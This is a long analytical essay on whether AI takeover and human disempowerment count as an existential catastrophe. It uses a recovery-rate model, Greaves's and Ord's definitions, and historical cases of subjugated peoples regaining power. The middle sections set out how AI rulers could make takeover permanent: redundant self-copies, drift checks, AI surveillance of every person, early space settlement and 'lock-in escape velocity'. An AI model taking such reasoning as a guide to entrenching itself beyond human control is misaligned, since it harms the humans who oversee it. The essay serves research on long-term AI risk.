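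She admits that calling the discovery a catastrophe as well would do little harm. People wouldn't waste effort trying to prevent the discovery, because they couldn't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely.

The same method gives the wrong result for the takeover if the event is described only as "a dictatorship takes over", because people who see a 95% chance of recovery will calculate a small loss. The description also has to include the fact that the regime is permanent, which the people living under it don't know.

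Greaves also considers using objective chances, such as the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A full account of the dictatorship's technology would show that the chance of overthrowing it fell sharply at the takeover, whatever anyone believed. She still leans towards probabilities based on evidence, because it is unclear which level of description, such as psychology or social science, objective chances should be based on.

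The catastrophe may also come later than the takeover. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reports that when a disaster has delayed effects, Ord dates it by the point of no return. If AI systems took power in 2040 but humans could still have switched them off until 2050, the catastrophe would date from 2050 under this rule. On an expected-value definition, most of the loss might already have happened in 2040 if humans were unlikely to switch them off.

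Gradual disempowerment may have no clear date. Suppose 44 decisions to hand work and authority to AI systems each remove 10% of the remaining expected value. Each falls well short of the 50% threshold in Greaves's test, but together they leave only about 1% of the original expected value. A definition based on a single catastrophic event could miss this, unless the whole process counts as the event. Greaves's version with objective chances has an advantage here because it compares expected value at two dates without identifying what happened in between.

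### Judging permanence without observing it

Nobody living under AI rule could observe that it was permanent. Greaves points out that even if a takeover seemed very likely to last, someone assessing it soon afterwards couldn't be certain that it would. A thousand years of AI rule wouldn't prove that it was permanent either, because a revolution could still end it. Permanence could be proven only at the end of humanity's possible history.

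Permanence makes forecasts of disempowerment hard to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one version of the survey question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment covered only the next 100 years. At the end of that period, an observer could tell whether humans had gone extinct, but judging whether they had been permanently disempowered would still require a prediction about all the centuries to come.

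Judgements of permanence therefore have to rest on what prevents recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that failure to recover by a certain date doesn't establish permanence, and that anyone who claims it must explain why recovery will remain out of reach. Bostrom similarly says that a plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why the survivors never rebuild. He adds that a civilisation stuck at one level of technology is more likely to advance or collapse the longer the period considered. A known mechanism that would keep blocking every attempt at change is stronger evidence of permanence than a long record of stability.

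People can still act on such a judgement before they are sure of it. Greaves notes that lowering the chance of a takeover that would probably be permanent reduces existential risk, even if "existential catastrophe" refers only to losses that turn out to last.

However, wrongly judging disempowerment to be permanent could itself do harm. *Death, unity, and the brain* describes a version of this problem in medicine. Doctors who rely on permanent cessation usually wait two to five minutes after circulation stops, although a heartbeat can return by itself as late as ten minutes after prolonged resuscitation. If they decide not to intervene, they make recovery much less likely, so their judgement is partly self-fulfilling. People under AI rule who wrongly concluded that their position was permanent might likewise stop looking for a way out. In Secret lock-in, people lose no chance of escape by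 learning the truth, because they have none. Under the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, a convincing false report that escape was impossible could destroy that chance.

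## Disempowerment that is very long but ends

Suppose AI systems rule for 1,000 years, 100,000 years or 100 million years, and humans then regain all the influence they lost. These periods are 0.0001%, 0.01% and 10% of the billion years that Parfit and Bostrom allow for life on Earth. All three fall well short of a 50% loss, the lower of the two thresholds Greaves suggests. If everyone were sure of the recovery, none of them would be an existential catastrophe on her definition.

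AI rule that ended after 100,000 or 100 million years would still be very long. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* puts the age of our species at about 300,000 years, so 100,000 years of AI rule would last a third as long as humans have existed. The paper also gives the typical lifespan of a species as roughly a million years. If humanity could otherwise expect only another million years, 100,000 years would be 10% of its future, and 100 million years would be far longer than all of it. But if our descendants could move to other stars and last a thousand times longer than the Earth stays habitable, 100 million years would be about 0.01% of their future.

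### The recovery-rate model

People living under AI rule wouldn't know when it was going to end. A simple model therefore replaces the fixed period with a chance of recovery each year. It needs two numbers:

- **N** is the number of years that the future lasts, counting from the takeover.
- **h** is the recovery rate, the chance per year that disempowered humans regain lasting influence.

Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve showing how much value humanity achieves at each moment. This model simplifies the curve by assuming that every year under human control is worth the same, every year under AI rule is worth nothing, and full value returns on the day humans recover. It also assumes a constant recovery rate.

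The probability that AI rule is still in place after t years is then e^(−ht), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Averaging this probability over all N years gives the expected share of the future's value that humanity loses:

(1 − e^(−hN)) / (hN)

The table shows the results when N is a billion years. The average wait, 1/h, is how long recovery would take on average if time were unlimited.

| Recovery rate per year | Average wait | Expected share lost | Chance that humans never recover |
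|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 10% | 0.005% |
| 1.6 in a billion | 630 million years | 50% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 63% | 37% |
| 2.1 in ten billion | 4.8 billion years | 90% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion years | 99.5% | 99% |

A takeover passes Greaves's test at the 50% threshold if h is below about 1.6 in a billion, and at the 90% threshold if h is below about 2.1 in ten billion. With h at about 1.6 in a billion, humans would still have an 80% chance of recovering at some point. Half the expected value would be lost anyway, because many of those recoveries would come late and there is a 20% chance that humans would never recover.

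The expected loss changes gradually around the 50% threshold of 1.6 in a billion. At a recovery rate of 1.5 in a billion the loss is 52%, and at 1.7 it is 48%, so people have almost the same reason to prevent either takeover. The threshold also depends on N, because the result depends only on h multiplied by N. If the future could last a trillion years, the threshold would drop to 1.6 in a trillion. "Permanent" therefore refers to a range of very low recovery rates with no natural cutoff.

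### Why a sharp term is still useful

*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if something like the dichotomous view is true, so that likely futures are either very good or very bad.

The model gives some reason to expect a fairly sharp division in this case. The expected loss rises from 10% to 90% as h falls from 1 in 100 million to about 2 in 10 billion, a factor of roughly 47. People's uncertainty about h is much wider than that. Someone who thought h could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely, would put only about a sixth of their probability in this middle range. The rest would be on values of h for which the expected loss is either less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of humanity's future.

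This uncertainty also makes it risky to use a single best guess for h. Suppose there is a 50% chance that h is 1 in 10,000 and a 50% chance that it is zero. Using the average rate, 1 in 20,000, in the formula gives a loss of 0.002%, but the true expected loss is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that AI rule never ends. For someone this unsure, the important question is how likely h is to be almost zero, and "is it permanent?" is a reasonable shorthand for that.

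*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the sharp division for futures in general, partly because different groups might divide up the universe and use their shares very differently. A commenter on Forethought's critique of maxipok defended a weaker version, in which most things that could get locked in and move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. That seems plausible for AI rule that never ends, but it doesn't fit rule that ends after 100 million years, which leaves 90% of the future intact.

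A sharp term can also lead people to ignore large temporary losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 marks values with the action, and 0 marks values without it. The term before the plus sign comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and the term after it comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

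Suppose a takeover has already happened. There is a 10% chance that AI rule will never end, leaving a future worth 0, and a 90% chance that it will end after 100 million years, leaving a future worth 90. One plan would cut the chance of endless rule to 6%, for an expected gain of 4% × 90 = 3.6. A second plan would not change that chance but would shorten the temporary rule to 50 million years, raising the value of that future from 90 to 95, for an expected gain of 90% × 5 = 4.5. The second plan is better, but anyone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would choose the first.

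### What humans could lose while they wait

In the model, the future ends on a fixed date, as it might if the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. Ord points out that the end could instead depend on what humanity does. For example, humans might be likely to destroy themselves about a million years after developing some technology. If AI rule delayed that technology by 100,000 years, it would delay the end by the same amount, and humans would have as many free years as they would have had without it.

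Some resources disappear while humans wait, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that each year's delay in setting out loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or roughly three galaxies. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02%, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. Pablo (2023), in an EA Forum entry on such delays, suggests a loss of perhaps a billionth of all attainable value per decade, which is half Ord's rate.

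These losses are huge in absolute terms. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential human lives, even counting only biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that standard, a delay of 1,000 or even 100,000 years loses very little of the total.

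A long AI takeover can look less serious if we count resources in space. AI rule lasting 100 million years would use up 10% of the Earth's remaining habitable time, but only about 2% of the galaxies we can now reach would become unreachable. Stars will keep forming in the others for at least a trillion years.

However, these figures hold only if self-copying machines launched by the AI rulers don't take the galaxies in the meantime. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, builds on earlier work showing that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send such machines to every reachable galaxy. If the machines left at close to the speed of light in the first century of AI rule, humans who regained power 900 years later would have almost no chance of overtaking them.

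Recovery can also be partial for more ordinary reasons. Humans might regain their governments but inherit a ruined biosphere, or regain control of their own affairs while AI systems keep control of space. Let r be the share of the original yearly value that humans get back. If recovery comes quickly, the expected loss is close to 1 − r of the future's value, so with r at 30%, humanity loses about 70% even if AI rule lasts only a year. A short period of AI rule therefore doesn't show that the loss was small, though how much value a small share of cosmic resources would provide is disputed.

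Humans might also recover fully and then lose their influence again. If periods of AI rule lasted 10,000 years on average and periods of freedom lasted 1,000, humans would spend about 91% of their future disempowered. That would exceed even the 90% threshold, although each period of AI rule would be brief compared with a billion years. The model avoids this problem only because it defines recovery as regaining *lasting* influence.

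Long subjection could change what people value. After 4,000 generations under AI rule, people might not want to run the world, or might use their regained power in ways that we would find worthless. Ord raises a similar worry about any civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Its values could drift so far that we might say another civilisation had replaced it, and he thinks it is unclear whether that would generally be for better or worse. Free humans' values would drift too, so only the additional damage should be attributed to AI rule.

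To see how much this could matter, suppose that each year of AI rule destroys a fixed fraction d of the value that humans could still achieve after recovering. If the future is very long compared with the wait, the expected loss from this damage is about:

d / (h + d)

If humans have a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovering each year (h), and the yearly loss (d) is Ord's figure for disappearing galaxies, one in 5 billion, the total loss is about 0.0002%. If subjection instead damages values by 1 in 10,000 a year, the total loss is 50%. The average wait for recovery is 10,000 years in both cases. Whether a temporary takeover is an existential catastrophe can therefore depend less on how long it lasts than on whether humans recover faster than the damage builds up.

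### An unlikely recovery

In the last row of the table, humans have about a 1% chance of ever recovering, the same as in Greaves's dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. The takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 100 to about 0.5. If humans win back their influence soon, the expected value returns to nearly 100.

Greaves describes this sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the latter term for a successful escape. They took "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, the whole expected value of humanity's future just before it. Possible examples include the origin of life and the Industrial Revolution.

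Using both labels lets people say, without seeming to contradict themselves, that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given the evidence at the time, and that it turned out to do far less damage than anyone had reason to expect. Both claims are true, because the good outcome doesn't mean that people were wrong to fear the takeover.

A recovery that everyone expected wouldn't be a eucatastrophe. Greaves notes that the arrival of a good outcome barely raises expected value if it was already almost certain. With a recovery rate of 1 in 10,000, the takeover lowers expected value only from 100 to 99.999, so the eventual recovery can restore very little. Even if the recovery were the greatest day in the lives of everyone who saw it, neither it nor the takeover would count as existential on these definitions.

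Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the later gain balances out the catastrophe, but this is true only if recovery comes early enough. Suppose the unlikely recovery happens after 900 million years of AI rule. The remaining 100 million years are worth 10 if humans are free, but their expected value just before recovery was only about 0.005 because recovery was so unlikely. Recovery multiplies that value by 2,000, so it easily qualifies as a eucatastrophe even though humanity has lost 90% of its future.

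### The people who live before the recovery

If a billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a hundred years, then a trillion people would live under AI rule over 100,000 years. That is more than a hundred times the number of people alive today, but only 0.01% of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate. Many people will feel that the reasoning is mistaken if it treats a trillion people living under AI rule as negligible.

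Bostrom's argument doesn't imply that any of these people matters less than anyone else, because he assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on when someone lives it. The percentage is tiny only because he compares the trillion with such a large number. The world wars were not minor, even though they barely show up on his population graph.

The model crudely assigns a value of zero to every year under AI rule. This undervalues the lives of comfortable people, which may be well worth living, and greatly overvalues the lives of people whom the rulers torture. Giving those years a negative value would still rarely change the classification. 100,000 years of AI rule would cancel half the value of a billion-year future only if each of those years were about 5,000 times as bad as a free year is good.

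The moral disagreement becomes sharper if humanity has to choose between 100,000 years of AI rule, followed by a guaranteed recovery, and a 1 in 5,000 risk of permanent AI rule. In the model, humanity would lose 0.01% of the future under the temporary rule and 0.02% in expectation by taking the risk, so it should choose the temporary rule. That choice would guarantee the subjection of a trillion people in order to avoid permanent rule that would probably never have happened.

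Someone who judges the bargain by total value can reply that refusing it would recklessly risk 10¹⁶ lives. But an objector can accept that calculation and still think it wrong to impose AI rule on a trillion people who never agreed to it. Ord acknowledges that his framework covers only value, and that personal freedoms or unbreakable rules may matter independently.

*Democratising Risk* argues that research on existential risk often relies on abstract definitions and tools that hide moral and empirical assumptions, and that these assumptions affect which risks people prioritise. The recovery-rate model is open to this criticism because its results depend so heavily on N. Dividing a thousand years of subjection by a billion tacitly assumes that those years should be judged by their share of everything that could ever happen. A fairer description would give both the number of people affected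 and the share of the future lost, which for 100,000 years of AI rule would be a trillion people and 0.01%.

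## What could make AI rule irreversible

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Regimes have fallen because leaders died, heirs wanted something different, soldiers rebelled, foreigners invaded, or new technology changed who held power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove nearly all of these causes. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

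"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that a dominant institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It claims only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. It assumes that people set up the institution deliberately, using AI systems that do what people intended, and it leaves aside what would happen after a takeover by misaligned AI. The argument applies to AI rulers only if they can control their own copies and successors equally well.

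Permanently excluding humans from power should be easier than permanently preserving one set of aims. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of the future as locked in once its range of likely outcomes has narrowed sharply. Whether humans have any influence is one such feature, and it could become fixed even if everything else about AI rule kept changing. Similarly, people have overthrown many governments over the past 5,000 years, but chimpanzees have never gained political influence as a result.

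### Rulers who don't die

An AI ruler wouldn't age, and if it kept copies of itself in many places, an assassin could destroy only one of them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

How much removing death would prolong a regime depends on how often death is what ends one, and the evidence on this is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), that firms, cities and nations have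 no natural lifespan either, yet their values often change greatly.

Besides outliving their subjects, rulers could change what those subjects want. MacAskill expects a dictator with advanced technology to design a population that sincerely supports the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. AI rulers might breed or educate humans to be content without influence. They could also edit themselves. A ruler that made itself want to obey a doctrine, and want to keep that desire, would have no motive to undo the change.

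### Keeping the same aims

Digital copies can be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance per year of getting a particular digit wrong, and once a year a program resets the digit to whatever most copies show. With three copies, the yearly chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with 11 about 1 in 2 billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the rulers would have to store them far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire could damage most of them.

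The file could contain a whole mind, and that stored AI system could answer questions about cases its makers never imagined. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral problem that modern technology has created. Forethought's essay compares consulting a stored AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

Perfect storage doesn't stop a mind from changing when someone runs it. An AI system has to learn about the world in order to act in it. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI system's aims are similar, learning could gradually shift them without any computing error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

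- Before an important decision, start up an unchanged copy from storage and ask it to judge.
- Give many copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they still agree.
- Have copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot.
- If a particular argument keeps changing the copies' minds, stop any of them from hearing it.

At the extreme, rulers could halt all philosophy and technological progress. But if they did this too early, they might still be stuck on Earth when the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

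These precautions should work well against random drift, because copies that drift in different directions outvote one another. They are weaker when the same experience leads every copy to the same new conclusion. A fresh copy might object, but somebody would have to decide whether the experienced copies had gone wrong or learned something. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they can't rule out every possible source.

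An AI trying to make its rule permanent would have an advantage over people with the same goal, because it could copy itself, while people would first have to build AI systems that shared their aims. It would lose this advantage if it wanted a more capable successor, because it would then face its own version of the alignment problem. A ruler without rivals could avoid the problem by never upgrading, or could spend centuries testing each upgrade, but neither option would be available in an arms race.

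### Enforcement without human staff

If AI systems did all the essential work, humans couldn't bring down the regime by refusing to cooperate and would have to attack it. *AGI and Lock-in* considers assigning one loyal AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times what the world economy produced. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would fall to about $3 trillion after three decades.

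AI rulers would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space the rulers didn't control, so they probably wouldn't need to watch everyone closely. Dangerous ideas would matter less to them than to human dictators, because dissidents wouldn't win over loyal AI systems.

Surveillance fails if the watcher doesn't understand what it sees. A human-level AI system could monitor a human but might not understand what a more capable AI system was doing, so the rulers would need to keep the best AI for themselves or ban any that was better than theirs. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. Using exact copies of an AI system lets the copies check one another for drift, but it adds to this danger because a hacker who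 finds a flaw in one has found it in all of them. Making the systems different would reduce that risk but lead to more disagreement between them.

### Running out of inventions

New technology has repeatedly changed which values spread. Farming brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. At technological maturity, there would be no major inventions left to make, so upheavals of this kind would stop. Advanced AI would also help rulers foresee problems, so they would be less likely to lose power through a mistake.

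This assumes that the list of important inventions is finite and that the rulers can stay in control while they work through it. They would probably be in most danger when invention was fastest, since any breakthrough could help a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* argues, however, that rulers who already had overwhelming force could be secure before the list ran out, because an invention is unlikely to favour one set of values so much that a powerless group could defeat them.

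Technological maturity would also stop the AI rulers from getting further ahead. If they let humans study, humans could eventually learn everything the rulers knew. But humans would still lack the factories, armies and territory to use that knowledge, and they could no longer hope to surprise the rulers with an invention.

### Settling space before any rival

Karnofsky (2021) writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war. He suggests three ways this threat might disappear. Whoever developed the most advanced AI a few months early might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology. Major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree never to attack one another. Or settlements in space might be much easier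 to defend than to conquer.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage in a war between star systems. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit targets from light-years away. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers had come for. If this is right, whoever settles a star system first could hold it indefinitely, even against a much richer enemy.

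Settlement could also begin quickly. Forethought's essay estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. The journeys could take up to about 100,000 years within the Milky Way alone, but humans who regained control of Earth a few centuries after the launch could hardly overtake spacecraft already travelling at close to the speed of light.

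This is speculative, since nobody has fought a war between stars. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, and the same could happen to defences in space. Distant colonies might also develop different aims, since messages between them would take years or millennia to arrive. That could divide the AI systems, but they would still control the colonies. Strong defences might even protect a few humans who had settled their own star system before the takeover.

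### When it becomes too late

People can permanently lose control long before the loss is visible. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo places the takeover at the point when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. In one of his examples, a laboratory has safely contained a superhuman AI system but doesn't know how to align it. Rivals will soon release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. AI systems might then take years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop them. In another example, AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition to slowing down can't be overcome. In a third, AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so partisan that governments can't take the risk seriously.

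*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes how this can happen step by step. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the abilities needed to respond to it, as HIV destroys the immune system that should fight it. The post divides those abilities into working out what is wrong, acting on it, and coordinating with others. AI could damage all three if people relied on it for advice, let it run their factories, and stopped trusting one another.

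A hypothetical example shows how the point of no return can come early. Suppose that humanity's ability to control AI systems starts at 100 and falls by 10% a year, while the ability needed to control them starts at 20 and rises by 20% a year. The two meet after about five and a half years. Humans still have 55% of their original ability then, but that is already too little to control the AI systems. They keep more than a tenth of it for another 16 years, during which elections, newspapers and protest marches might all look fairly normal.

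There can also be several such points. People might first become unable to stop AI systems from spreading through the economy, then unable to run hospitals and power stations without them, and finally unable to remove them from government. The post acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks take this form. Many spirals also stop. Most people recover from a bout of depression, for example, often because friends or doctors help them. But humanity would have no outside help, except perhaps from other AI systems.

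Rulers who take power without the technology for permanent rule need only enough control to survive while they develop it. Forethought's essay calls reaching this threshold "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government might secure its position for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, then 40, and so on.

Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If the risk were 10% at every stage, the government would have only about a 6% chance of getting through the 27 stages needed to last a billion years. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Longer stages are therefore not enough unless the rulers also become safer faster than new dangers appear.

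### Ways back that don't need a revolt

Humans could win back their influence, or whoever holds power could return it. To win it back, humans would need an opportunity and enough people, knowledge and equipment to act on it. A return of influence would require only a ruler who wants humans to have it, but if that ruler could later take everything back, humans would be governing with its permission and would have no lasting influence.

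**Conflict among AI systems.** *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that one institution has unchallenged military and economic dominance. A war between AI rulers could destroy the surveillance that kept humans powerless, and a losing side might arm humans or promise them a share of power. Humans would probably have little to offer in return, and the AI could break its promise after winning. AI powers might also avoid war through treaties. Forethought's essay suggests that two states could agree to build all their military and police AI to enforce a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to verify this.

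Even peaceful competition could make matters worse. Carlsmith worries that "locust-like" value systems, devoted to growth and power for their own sake, might outcompete ones that give weight to consciousness, beauty or preventing suffering. Rulers who set aside land and energy for humans would then lose out to rulers who didn't.

**Drift in the rulers' aims.** If the rulers' aims changed at random, returning power to humans would be one of countless things they might come to want. They could just as easily lose whatever slight concern had kept humans comfortable. Moral reflection offers more hope, though a ruler whom nobody can challenge never has to listen to opposing arguments. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions which keep studying philosophy might converge on similar behaviour wherever they started, and that behaviour could include respect for human self-government.

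**Error and decay.** Hanson points out that software "consistently rots", although it never dies. A reader added that companies decay too, through arrogance, bureaucracy and complacency. AI rulers could resist decay by restoring themselves from tested backups, which no company can do. If their systems failed anyway, humans could regain control only if they were able to run the world AI had built. After 4,000 generations without operating a power station, they might not know how to use the machinery they inherited.

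**Natural disaster.** Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster causes human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, roughly a thousand disasters that severe would occur in a billion years. Most would threaten humans more than the AI systems ruling them. AI systems don't catch diseases, and with nuclear power they could keep running through years when volcanic dust blocked the Sun and killed crops.

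**Another civilisation.** Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could overthrow an otherwise secure AI regime, since the aliens might be stronger when they first met it. They cite a model in which this meeting is probably billions of years away, while Hanson expects it in roughly one billion years. The aliens would also need some reason to put humans back in charge. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have isolated groups of galaxies from each other, so a regime that controlled one group would never meet an outsider.

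**Rulers who return power.** AI rulers might return power to humans, either because they took control only to prevent a war or because they later decided that humans should govern themselves. They could make this last by using the same technology that secured their own rule, for instance by building police and military systems that would enforce human self-government even against the AIs themselves.

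The model in the previous section gives humans the same chance of recovery every year, which is a poor fit when recovery depends on the rulers choosing to return power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rulers want to return power and would do so within a century, and an 80% chance that they never will. If they haven't done so after a century, the chance that they ever will is close to zero. An opportunity for humans to take power back themselves, such as a war between AI rulers, might still come at any time.

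### Can anything last for a million years?

Some philosophers and economists doubt that events this century can have predictable effects over such long periods. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney notes that experts often predict politics and economics poorly, that forecasts get worse over longer periods, and that hardly anyone has successfully predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead. He models the problem with "exogenous nullifying events", after which people's earlier actions no longer make a difference. If such an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, an effect would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

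Nullifying events could end either AI rule or human control. Humans might regain their influence after a takeover, or they might prevent one takeover and lose control in another a century later. Preventing a takeover makes a lasting difference only if both human control and AI rule would have lasted.

MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't guarantee future instability. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles into one slot. If death, invention and conquest have caused most of history's changes, a world without them could settle too. In Tarsney's terms, the yearly chance of a nullifying event could fall almost to zero.

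Karnofsky adds that a society that isn't locked in could become so in any year, while one that is locked in may never get out. This argument is persuasive only if getting out is much harder than getting in. If a free society had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society had a 1 in a million chance each year of becoming free, a society would be locked in 99.9% of the time in the long run. If the two chances were equal, it would be locked in half the time.

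The case for lasting effects is much stronger over millions of years than over billions. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime's yearly risk of falling would have to average about 7 in 10 million. For a billion years, it would have to average about 7 in 10 billion, and no known political system has had a failure rate close to that low. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by stagnating completely. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered.

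Hanson doubts that anyone will gain enough power to cause lock-in. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI system getting far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Without such a lead, many competing powers would keep changing the world and one another. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might itself become permanent.

Hanson's objection is much stronger against permanent rule by one AI system than against the permanent exclusion of humans. Karnofsky describes a future in which competition never ends but its results are still predictable, because the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings come to fill most of the galaxy. Rulers would keep changing, but humans would remain too weak to influence any of them. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which the future stays open. That would give humans a better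 chance of regaining power, but he suggests that someone might have to preserve it deliberately, which disempowered humans would be unable to do.

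## How subjugated peoples regained power, and whether AI would block it

No people has lived under AI rule, so the closest evidence about recovery comes from peoples whom other humans conquered or enslaved. Some regained power after centuries, while many never did. Those who recovered often had leverage because their rulers needed something from them, such as labour, that AI rulers might not need.

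### Four recoveries

Sparta conquered neighbouring Messenia in the 8th or 7th century BC and turned many of its people into helots, who had to stay on the land and hand over part of each harvest. Helots far outnumbered Spartan citizens, but when they rebelled after an earthquake in 464 BC, Sparta kept control of Messenia. According to the University of Cincinnati's *A Case of Liberation*, the Theban general Epaminondas defeated the Spartan army at Leuctra in 371 BC, its first major defeat in open battle for about three centuries. When he invaded Sparta's home territory the next year, many Messenians revolted, and he helped them found their own city. Sparta had ruled the Messenians for about 350 years, if the traditional dates are right.

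In Saint-Domingue, a French colony on the island of Hispaniola, enslaved people made up roughly nine-tenths of the population when they rebelled in August 1791. French officials there abolished slavery in 1793, when they badly needed the rebels' help against Spain and Britain. In 1802, Napoleon sent about 31,000 soldiers to take back control. Several Black generals served with the French at first but changed sides when it became clear that Napoleon meant to restore slavery. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, and the British navy cut off its supplies. The colony declared independence as Haiti on 1 January 1804, a little over a century after Spain had recognised French rule there. The historians J. R. McNeill and Laurent Dubois argue that disease and armed resistance together made it impossible for France to reconquer the colony.

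Prussia, Austria and Russia divided up the last of Poland in 1795. Poles fought Russia with an army of about 150,000 in 1830–31 and lost, and another uprising failed in 1863. By the end of the First World War in 1918, all three empires ruling Poland had collapsed, and Poles regained their state after 123 years. Germany, which now included Prussia, and Austria-Hungary had fought Russia in the war, so a clear victory for either side would probably have left Poles under a victorious empire.

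British rule in India grew from the East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 and ended in 1947. In the 1930s, fewer than 200,000 Britons lived among about 350 million people, so the government depended on Indian soldiers, police and clerks. Gandhi, Nehru and other leaders who had trained as lawyers in London organised mass refusals to cooperate. Britain came out of the Second World War deeply in debt, partly to India itself, and thousands of Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946. Many British voters and politicians no longer believed that Britain had any right to rule India. Historians disagree about how much each of these causes mattered.

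### Peoples who never recovered

Spanish colonists forced the Taíno of Hispaniola to work, and disease, violence and overwork destroyed their society within a few decades of 1492. The colonists then brought in enslaved Africans to replace them. The colonists depended heavily on forced labour, but this didn't protect the Taíno, because they could force others to do the work.

In Tasmania, British colonists wanted land and had little use for Aboriginal labour. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British settled in 1803. By the mid-1830s violence and disease had left only a few hundred, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. Their descendants live in Tasmania today but have never regained sovereignty over it. Tasmania is probably a closer parallel to rule by indifferent AI systems than any of the four recoveries, because such systems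 would also want people's resources and have little use for their labour.

Similar rebellions could also fail. In 1795, while the revolution in Saint-Domingue was under way, free people of mixed race led an uprising against the British in Grenada, another Caribbean plantation colony. They had French support, and many enslaved people joined them. The British put down the uprising within 16 months, and about 7,000 enslaved people died.

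A people can also survive and have a flourishing culture without regaining much power. The longer version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art, share their knowledge more widely and build closer ties between tribes, but these peoples remain marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture could have a similar place in a world run by AI.

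### What hundreds of campaigns show

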